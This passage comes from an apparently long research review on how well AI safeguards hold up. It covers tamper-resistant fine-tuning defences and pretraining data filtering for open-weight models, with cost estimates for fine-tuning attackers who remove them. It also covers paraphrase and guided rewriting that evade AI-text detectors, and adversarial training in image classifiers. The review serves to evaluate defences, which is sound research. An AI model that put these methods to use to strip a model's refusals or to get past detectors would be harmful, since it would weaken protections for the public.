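The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, which is the best outcome for an attacker. CTRAP is meant to ruin an attacked model, but the model it protected kept most of its ability. VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing despite small changes to its weights, worked much better. On Qwen3, the attacked model performed little better than guessing. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates.

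VAA succeeded on Zephyr but left it with a lower score than the undefended model, which got 66.4% on the same questions before any attack. Zloczower and colleagues ran the attacks for only three passes, so they do not know whether VAA would hold for longer. They ran each attack with only one random seed and one set of harmful examples, and they tested none of the defences that work like RepNoise. Qi and colleagues' work suggests that individual figures could change with another seed. A new seed is less likely to reverse the overall pattern, which appeared on all four models.

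### Removing the knowledge before release

All the defences above start from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* tests leaving that material out of the training data instead. The researchers listed terms connected with biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. A looser version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back during the last phase of training. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

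They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered data and found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned them on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models.

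A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, largely prevented this. But no defence they tried, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that someone who can search for the right paper could also read it, which limits how much the model adds in such cases.

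Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

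### Larger models and stronger filters

Later experiments have tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, usually with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering had more effect on the larger models. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

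They then fine-tuned the models on medical text until the models matched unfiltered ones. At the largest size, this took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, which tries to remove knowledge after training. Filtering out whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, was only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data, but once every 50 steps they added an extra step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The table shows how many million tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

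| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Word-level filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times on the smallest model to 20 times on the largest, with little effect on general text. RMU added little at any model size. DETER's advantage did not last as well on medical exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering but ended level with word-level filtering.

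Filtering is also a common safeguard for AI models of biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. Larger models needed more computing, but fine-tuning even the largest cost only about $47 to $79.

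All these models are much smaller than the best open-weight ones, and there is little evidence on larger models. In early *TamperBench* tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to make harmful as models with 8 billion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filters.

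### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Defenders can accept this and still argue that a breakable safeguard is worth having. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make removing them "sufficiently onerous". Safes work the same way, since a burglar who needs an hour to open one may give up or get caught.

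This argument is strongest for people who don't want to remove a safeguard. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can accidentally weaken its refusals, and Qi and colleagues agree that preventing this would be useful. In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, while a version with a defence called CRL had 0.26. Malicious attacks raised both versions to 0.85.

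So far, computing costs for deliberate attackers are very low. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. They base this on the original experiment, in which four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. One run that updates all the weights would cost about $50.

Undoing DETER takes 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering, but that is still very little. Fine-tuning the largest DETER model on 2.09 million tokens would take about 40 seconds on one chip and cost about four cents. This estimate uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per weight per token, and the chip speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

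The largest DETER model was about 9 times the size of the smallest, and undoing its safeguard took about 49 times as much computing. This trend is encouraging, but if it continued, undoing the safeguard on a model with about 86 billion weights would cost roughly $100, which is still within an ordinary person's budget. The forecast is weak because it rests on four small models, and Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest.

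Computing may not be the main expense, however. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money, but argues that good data is the real obstacle. Its attack used a ready-made collection of documents from the WMDP project, which spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. The paper suggests that assembling such a collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and that dangerous material would be harder to obtain than this fairly harmless substitute. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and they note that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

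If that is right, the data could cost hundreds of times as much as the computing, which would stop many people who work alone. But nobody has measured how good the data has to be. The cost of fine-tuning also matters less if attackers have an easier method, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some of these defences fail against cheaper methods that need no training.

The comparison with safes also fails because opening one safe does not open the others, whereas a model without its safeguards is a file that anyone can copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Suppose it costs $50,000 to restore some dangerous knowledge to a model. That would deter nearly everyone who had to pay it, but once one person has paid and posted the result online, everyone else can download it for free.

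## Can a detector of AI-written text be trained against paraphrase?

Training a detector on paraphrases makes it better at recognising reworded AI text, but so far the benefit has mostly disappeared when someone rewrites the text specifically to evade detection. Paraphrasing also takes very little effort, because anyone can ask a chatbot to reword a passage.

Many detectors score a passage with a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Machine-written text tends to use high-probability words. DetectGPT, released in 2023, changes a few words and measures how much the probability of the passage drops, since the drop is usually larger for machine text than for human text. Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. Other detectors are classifiers that learn cues from large collections of human and machine text.

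Rewording replaces likely words with less likely ones. Suppose a detector averages the natural logarithms of the word probabilities and treats anything above −1 as machine-written. A ten-word sentence in which every word has a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. If someone swaps two words for synonyms that each have a probability of 0.02, and the other probabilities stay the same, the score falls to −1.34 and the sentence passes as human-written.

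Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested detectors on texts in which about a fifth of the words had been replaced with synonyms. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, Binoculars' detection rate on machine texts fell from 74% to 30%, while a trained classifier's fell only from 23% to 17%. Shill and Nandi explain that classifiers rely on word choice and style, which synonyms leave mostly intact. A full paraphrase also changes sentence structure, so it can disturb those cues too.

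In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the detectors of the time against DIPPER, a model they built to reword and reorder whole paragraphs. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector DetectGPT caught 70.3% of texts from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but only 4.6% after DIPPER had paraphrased them. By an automatic measure, 94% of these paraphrases stayed closer to the original meaning than the average human paraphrase does. DetectGPT was already weak against larger models, catching only 14.3% of unparaphrased texts from OPT-13B.

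### How RADAR works

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, responded by training a detector and a paraphraser against each other. They took 160,000 human documents and had a language model continue the opening words of each one, which gave them a machine text to pair with every human text. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The paraphraser rewords a batch of machine texts.
2. The detector estimates the probability that each rewrite is human. The paraphraser receives this probability as a reward, and its weights change to make high-reward rewrites more likely.
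3. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites, learning to label both the originals and the rewrites as machine-written.
4. The program tests the detector on separate texts and stops when it no longer improves.

Let *D*(*x*) be the detector's probability that text *x* is human, and *G*(*m*) the paraphraser's version of a machine text *m*. With *h* as a human text, the detector's weights change to

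minimise E[−log *D*(*h*) − *λ* log(1 − *D*(*m*)) − *λ* log(1 − *D*(*G*(*m*)))]

Training adjusts the paraphraser to maximise E[*D*(*G*(*m*))], the average probability the detector assigns to its paraphrases being human-written, with a small bonus for variety. Hu and colleagues set *λ*, the weight on machine text in the detector's loss, to 0.5 because there are two machine texts for every human one.

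If the detector gives a rewrite a 0.9 chance of being human, the paraphraser's reward is 0.9 and the last term adds about 1.15 to the detector's loss. Once the detector learns to give similar rewrites only a 0.2 chance, the reward drops to 0.2 and the last term to about 0.11. The paraphraser then has to reword text differently to get a high reward again.

The paraphraser picks its words one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so gradients can't flow back through its choices, just as they can't through JPEG's rounding. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the paraphraser with reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward for each finished rewrite.

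Like Luo and colleagues' watermark training, RADAR learns the transformation instead of drawing it from a fixed list. Its paraphraser learns to produce rewrites that fool the current detector, but the detector trains only on the rewrites that one fairly small model produces. The reward also doesn't measure whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, so the detector may have trained partly on rewrites that no real writer would use.

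Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on texts from eight language models, paraphrasing them with both RADAR's own paraphraser and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which RADAR had not trained against. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. A detector that guessed would have an AUROC of 0.5.

| Detector | No paraphrase | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
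|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Word ranks | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |

RADAR did best on the paraphraser it had trained against, but it also did as well on GPT-3.5's paraphrases as on unparaphrased text. The three other detectors all lost accuracy on paraphrased text, and two of them usually ranked paraphrased machine text as more human than real human text. RADAR was slightly worse than the others on unparaphrased text. Better tuning might narrow that gap, since in one experiment raising *λ* to 0.6 improved the results both with and without paraphrasing.

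A school or publisher has to choose a threshold for flagging text, though, and RADAR performs much worse at a strict one. At a 1% false positive rate, Shill and Nandi found that it caught 24% of machine texts before DIPPER paraphrased them and 21% afterwards. Binoculars, which was not trained against paraphrase, caught 68% of the paraphrased texts. If 500 of 10,000 essays were paraphrased machine text and the rest were human-written, RADAR would catch about 105 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 95 of the other 9,500, so nearly half of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

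RADAR also has trouble detecting human text that a machine has reworded. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, found that at a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 66.8% of texts a model had written from scratch, but 12.2% of human texts a model had rewritten. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models, some from 2026, rewrite passages by US federal agencies. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the human originals, RADAR caught 4% of the AI versions, which is no better than guessing.

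### Later training on paraphrases

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, used a simpler method than RADAR's. They added DIPPER's paraphrases to the training data once, instead of training a paraphraser alongside the detector. Their detector sorts texts into four classes: human, lightly polished by AI, heavily reworked by AI, and written entirely by AI. With four classes, guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

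The table shows the percentage of news texts that the detector classified correctly. GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 produced the AI-assisted texts, and GPT-5.1 served as a paraphraser that the detector had never trained on.

| AI model and training | No paraphrase | DIPPER | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary training | 98.1 | 77.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o, DIPPER added | 98.6 | 94.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude, ordinary training | 97.5 | 67.9 | 49.0 |
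| Claude, DIPPER added | 96.9 | 94.9 | 81.3 |

Training on one paraphraser clearly helped against another, with almost no loss of accuracy on unparaphrased text. Training on a quarter as many paraphrases gave most of the benefit against DIPPER, and adding texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice gave no consistent further gain. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how many texts the detector would catch at a strict false positive rate. Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased only the texts with some AI involvement, so any trace of a paraphraser was a reliable sign of AI during training, which may not be true elsewhere.

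Adding paraphrases to the training data doesn't always help. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 1.55 million texts and found that extra paraphrases did not improve their best version. Much of their data came from a benchmark that already includes altered texts, which may have left little to gain. They also made the extra paraphrases with a small model and kept only those close to the original meaning, so these examples may have been too easy to improve the detector.

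Mady and colleagues' detector gained slightly more from cleaning up text before scoring it than from training on altered text. Some evaders insert invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and software can mostly reverse both changes. Across all the benchmark's alterations, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 79.5% of machine texts without training on these tricks or cleaning them up. Training alone raised this to 93.8%, cleaning alone to 94.5%, and both together to 96.6%. A paraphrase is much harder to reverse, because many different originals could have led to the same rewrite.

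### Commercial detectors and deliberate evasion

Commercial detectors are now very accurate on text that nobody has tried to disguise. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. When AI models wrote from a short prompt, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of scientific ones.

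*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a paraphrasing tool, which Epoch AI did not, using a commercial service that rewrites text to pass as human. After the rewriting, Pangram's average AI score on recent academic abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04. The correlation between Pangram's scores and GPTZero's fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so checking one detector's result against the other became much less useful.

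Rewriting services vary widely in how well they evade detectors. Wang and colleagues analysed a public comparison of eleven services, in which seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that each rewritten text was human-written. The average ranged from 13% for the least effective service to 96% for the most effective. A company that tested its detector against only one of these services could easily misjudge its robustness.

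An adversary can also evade detectors by changing the model that writes the text. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) reports a University of Florida study in which a simple change to a language model left commercial detectors unable to distinguish its text from human writing. The researchers concluded that nobody should use these tools to decide misconduct cases.

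Rewriting evades detection much more effectively when a detector's scores guide it. In tests on RADAR, *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary paraphrasing raised the share of machine texts caught at 1% false positives by 8.57%, while guided rewriting cut that share by 64.49%. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) tested guided rewriting on four other detectors. The detectors' average detection rate fell to 2.4% at 1% false positives, and their average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

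RADAR's paraphraser also learned from a detector's scores, so Hu and colleagues had anticipated this general kind of attack. But their simulated attacker was a small model from 2023 that stopped learning when training ended. A real attacker can use a newer model and train it against the finished detector.

### When people's own writing is reworded

Most tests of paraphrasing compare altered machine texts with unaltered human ones. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and translation tools, so Shill and Nandi applied each change to both human and machine texts. They tested nine detectors on two collections.

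The table shows how DIPPER's paraphrasing affected four of the detectors on the first collection. The last two columns use a threshold that flags 1% of untouched human texts.

| Detector | AUROC, nothing paraphrased | AUROC, only machine texts paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Machine texts caught, before and after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74%, 68% | 14% |
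| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69%, 59% | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24%, 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23%, 19% | 7% |

Three of these four detectors did better on paraphrased text by the usual measure, AUROC, but all four caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. Both can happen because paraphrasing makes the scores of machine texts more alike. Suppose human texts score between 1 and 3, and the threshold is 5. If 70% of machine texts score 8 and the rest score 0, the AUROC is 0.7 and the detector catches 70%. If paraphrasing moves every machine text to 4, the AUROC rises to 1, but the detector catches none.

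DIPPER also made human texts score as more machine-like. Shill and Nandi conclude that a paraphraser leaves its own signature on whatever it rewrites. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light paraphrasing by a small model added patterns that made machine text easier to detect. A detector that learns these patterns will do well on paraphrased machine text, but it may also flag people who used the same tool on their own writing.

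RADAR flagged few of the human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, but it did much worse on the second collection when Shill and Nandi used texts translated into another language and back. Its AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 on the usual test, but it was 0.554 when both human and machine texts were translated, and RADAR then flagged 37% of the human texts. It was also unreliable on short passages, flagging 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

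Whether a detector is wrong to flag human writing that an AI has paraphrased depends on the rules the writer had to follow. Hu and colleagues labelled such texts as machine-written in their tests, so they counted a flag as a success. That suits a school that forbids all AI help, but a school that allows students to use AI for grammar would accuse students who had followed its rules if it relied on these flags.

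Detectors can mistake human writing for AI-written text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, but it notes that this result may not apply to current detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered them from others, and the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13 detectors.

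Error rates also depend on which verdicts people act on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero rarely labelled a human essay "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones also counted as positives.

Writers can lose work when detectors mistake their writing for AI text. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says she sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself, and she has since changed her writing style.

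Shill and Nandi also tried using paraphrase as a defence. Since an evader can't control how someone else's paraphraser will reword a text, they paraphrased each document five times and scored the results instead of the original. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on texts that DIPPER had already paraphrased. The gap between the average human and machine scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, because the same paraphraser had reworded every text. Shill and Nandi note that a 2025 system trained to undo paraphrasing did improve detection, so the failure may be specific to adding more paraphrase.

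### Searching the provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which an AI provider stores everything its model writes and checks passages against that record, rather than relying on differences between machine and human text. When someone submits a passage, the provider searches for the most similar stored text and flags the passage if the similarity is above a threshold. A paraphrase has to keep roughly the same content to be useful, so it should still resemble its source. For the same reason, Krishna and colleagues argue that theoretical limits on detection don't apply to this method.

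Krishna and colleagues tested the search on two databases, each holding 15 million machine-written texts, and allowed 1% false positives. It found 97.3% of paraphrased texts in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. A larger database contains more chance resemblances, and the Wikipedia figure had been 90.0% with one million stored texts. The researchers expected a popular service to answer millions of requests a day, so 15 million texts might be only a few days' output. The search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrased passages about 20 words long, and worked best on passages of about 50 words or more.

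With 9,000 stored texts, matching shared words found 95.2% of heavily paraphrased passages from GPT-2 XL, while comparing overall meaning found 75.4%. Names and other rare words probably help word matching, since a paraphraser usually has to keep them.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven of today's rewriting services and found that each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any, depending on the service. But even the service that was worst at keeping numbers kept 43 of 56, so a search would still have had many numbers to match. Wang and colleagues did not test retrieval on the rewritten texts.

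Retrieval can also wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated. If a student asks a chatbot to correct an essay, the provider stores a corrected version that closely resembles the student's draft, and a later search could match that draft even if the student never used the corrections. Krishna and colleagues raise a privacy problem too, because each search reveals something about what other customers have generated.

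Each provider can search only its own records, so a school would have to ask every company whose model a student might have used. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

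## Does training against some transformations protect against others?

Training against some transformations usually helps against others only if both affect the model in similar ways, and it isn't always obvious which ones do. The clearest evidence comes from older image recognition experiments, where researchers could control exactly which distortions a network had trained on.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Two of the distortions they used look much the same to people: salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on uniform noise recognised pictures with that noise better than people did, but its accuracy was close to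 guessing on salt-and-pepper noise. The reverse was true as well. Training on more distortions barely helped. Networks that had learned to handle eight other distortions were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the noise missing from their training, while a network trained on that noise was right more than 70% of the time.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar transformations were by comparing how each one shifted a neural network's internal description of a picture. They then trained classifiers on 512 combinations of nine simple edits and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, classifiers made fewer errors when their training edits were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match). For example, laying shifted copies of a picture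 over each other looks rather like motion blur, and training on such pictures helped with motion blur, while training on colour changes did not.

Protection against a corruption depended more on the training edit most similar to it than on the average training edit. In one test, errors on pictures with a type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise. A broad family of transformations can therefore help with many corruptions, even if few of the training edits resemble any particular one.

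Mintun and colleagues also built a benchmark of ten corruptions that differ from the standard ones but are about equally hard for an ordinary classifier. All the training methods they tested did worse on this benchmark than on the standard one, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to small squares of the training images, cut the error rate by 8.8 points on the standard benchmark but by only 1.1 on the new one.

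### Attacks left out of the training

These corruptions were random, whereas an opponent would look for the most damaging version. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack and used six of them to test models trained on the other two. The six included warping the picture and adding fog or snow patterns optimised to mislead the classifier. On their scale, a score of 100 means that a model resists an attack as well as the best models trained against it.

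The table shows models trained against a faint attack, which can change every pixel by up to a set limit, measured in brightness levels out of 255.

| Limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against the faint attack | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
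| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a limit of 4 tripled the score against the other attacks, so some of the protection carried over. Raising the limit to 16 improved the score against the faint attack but lowered it against the others. A designer who tested only the faint attack would have picked the model with a limit of 16, even though the model with a limit of 4 resisted the other attacks better and was more accurate on unaltered pictures.

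Training against an attack that limits the overall size of the change, rather than the change to each pixel, raised the average score on the six to 50.7. Training against both kinds of attack together took twice as much computation and raised it only to 50.9.

More ordinary training data helped much less against these attacks than against random corruptions. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, a large model trained on weakly labelled pictures made fewer errors than any of the special training methods. Its error rate rose only from 38.1% to 39.2% on the unfamiliar corruptions. Kang and colleagues trained a model of the same design on about a billion pictures, and the extra pictures raised its score against the six attacks from 13.4 to 19.0.

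The 2026 results on other safeguards are similarly mixed. Training a text detector on one paraphraser helped against a newer one, but PATCHER lost most of its benefit on one unfamiliar set of harmful examples.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Adding a second attack to training can make a model worse at resisting the first. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data, no classifier can resist two particular attacks at once.

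A small version of their argument uses pictures with one strong pixel and 100 weak ones. In a picture of class A, the strong pixel is +1, and each weak pixel varies randomly around an average of +0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. In class B, the signs are reversed. A faint attack can change every pixel by up to 0.4. A concentrated attack can change any number of pixels, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than 2.

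| What the classifier uses | No attack | Faint attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong pixel | 100% correct | 100% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak pixels | 98% | 2% | 96% |

The faint attack can't reverse the strong pixel, but it can lower every weak pixel in a class A picture by 0.4, so that they average −0.2. The concentrated attack can move the strong pixel from +1 to −1, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak ones.

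No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, even if it uses all the pixels. After the faint attack, a class A picture has a strong pixel of +1 and weak pixels that average −0.2. A class B picture looks exactly the same after the concentrated attack changes its strong pixel to +1, so any answer that is right for one picture is wrong for the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between faint changes and small rotations, which can hide the strong pixel among the weak ones.

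Real pictures are much more complex, and the conflict was milder in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on them. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only against the faint attack kept 71.0% accuracy against it, and one trained only against the concentrated attack kept 66.2% against that. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, a single classifier could keep 66.2% against an opponent who picked the worse attack for each picture. The best classifier trained on both attacks kept 61.1% against this opponent, about five points less, while the one trained only against the faint attack kept 16.4%.

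An opponent can also combine the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier against both faint changes and rotations. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the opponent could use only one of them, and 56.0% when the opponent could combine weaker versions of both. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combined edits also defeated many early image watermarks.

Better training can reduce the accuracy lost from combining attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains a model against a single simulated attack that uses the most damaging of three kinds of change at each step. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against the worst of the three from 40.6%, the best earlier result, to 47.0%.

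### When the model learns to spoil the simulated attack

Even within a single family of transformations, the simulated attack may be easier to defeat than a real one. The training loss falls whenever the simulated attack fails, so the classifier can lower the loss by misleading the procedure that searches for damaging changes. The classifier then looks robust in training but remains vulnerable to real attacks.

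The best-studied example is single-step adversarial training. The simulated attack computes the gradient once, then changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that should raise the loss. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, which finds more damaging changes but takes longer.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 in several ways, allowing each pixel to change by about 3% of the brightness range. They then tested the classifiers with a strong attack that took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

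| Simulated attack in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the strong attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full step from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One full step from a random starting point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One double-length step from a random starting point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

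The classifiers in the first and third rows had no robustness against the strong attack. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, because the classifier has overfitted to one narrow attack. They suggest that the training examples were too restricted. A full step from the original picture changes each pixel by the maximum amount or not at all, so the classifier never trains on anything in between. A double-length step also pushes every pixel to the limit.

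Suppose only one pixel can change, by up to 8 levels, and the classifier's loss is 0.5 with no change, 3.0 at a change of 4, and 0.2 at a change of 8. The gradient at the start shows that raising the pixel increases the loss. The single-step attack therefore raises it by the full 8 levels, where the classifier is right, and training lowers the loss there further. An attack with steps of 2 levels would reach 4 and succeed.

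*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a related failure, in which the classifier's gradient stops pointing towards damaging changes to the input. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the classifier after this collapse to a model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a particular trigger, and argues that it learns to depend on trigger-like patterns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that after the collapse a classifier almost completely forgets features that several categories share.

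Multi-step attacks are harder to disable than single-step ones, but training can still make them fail without making the model robust. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against three kinds of multi-step attack. It learned to ignore small changes to dark pixels, which protected it against the attack that changes pixels only slightly but also left the other two without a usable gradient. Its accuracy was only about 52% when the tests included attacks that don't use gradients.

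Watermarks fitted too closely to simulated JPEG compression failed in a similar way. So did language models that learned to raise an attacker's error only in the first few steps.

### How to recognise it

A sudden improvement against the training attack can be a warning sign that protection against stronger attacks has dropped. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy against the training attack suddenly rose while accuracy against a stronger attack suddenly fell.

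Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in much finer detail by saving the classifier every 100 batches of pictures. In one interval, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. A weaker, three-step attack did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy against it rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the classifier.

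Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust version of the classifier to a collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but the classifier lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the loss changed so little, gradient descent would barely push the weights back toward the robust version.

The only early warning Pan found before robustness collapsed was that the training attack and a multi-step attack on the same pictures pointed in increasingly different directions. Their similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Checking once per pass through the training data was too infrequent to catch this drop.

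A designer can use several kinds of test to detect the problem:

- Run a stronger attack at regular intervals during training. Wong and colleagues did this on a small batch of training pictures and stopped when accuracy collapsed, which rescued 38.9% accuracy from the run that had otherwise ended at zero.
- Try attacks that need no gradient. If they succeed where gradient attacks fail, the gradient is probably misleading.
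- Try adversarial examples made for other models. Yao and colleagues did this with the CIFAR-10 version of their classifier trained on several crops at once. It kept at least 69.5% accuracy against the borrowed examples and 54.4% against examples made for it directly. The direct attack should do more damage, so this result gave no sign of a spoiled gradient.

A designer who can detect the collapse may be able to undo it. Pan keeps a running average of the weights from earlier in training and resets the classifier to that average when accuracy under the ten-step attack drops. On CIFAR-10, half the runs of Pan's training method collapsed without this reset, and none did with it. The reset did not work for plain single-step training, where the average also drifts away from the robust weights.

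### What theory says about unforeseen attacks

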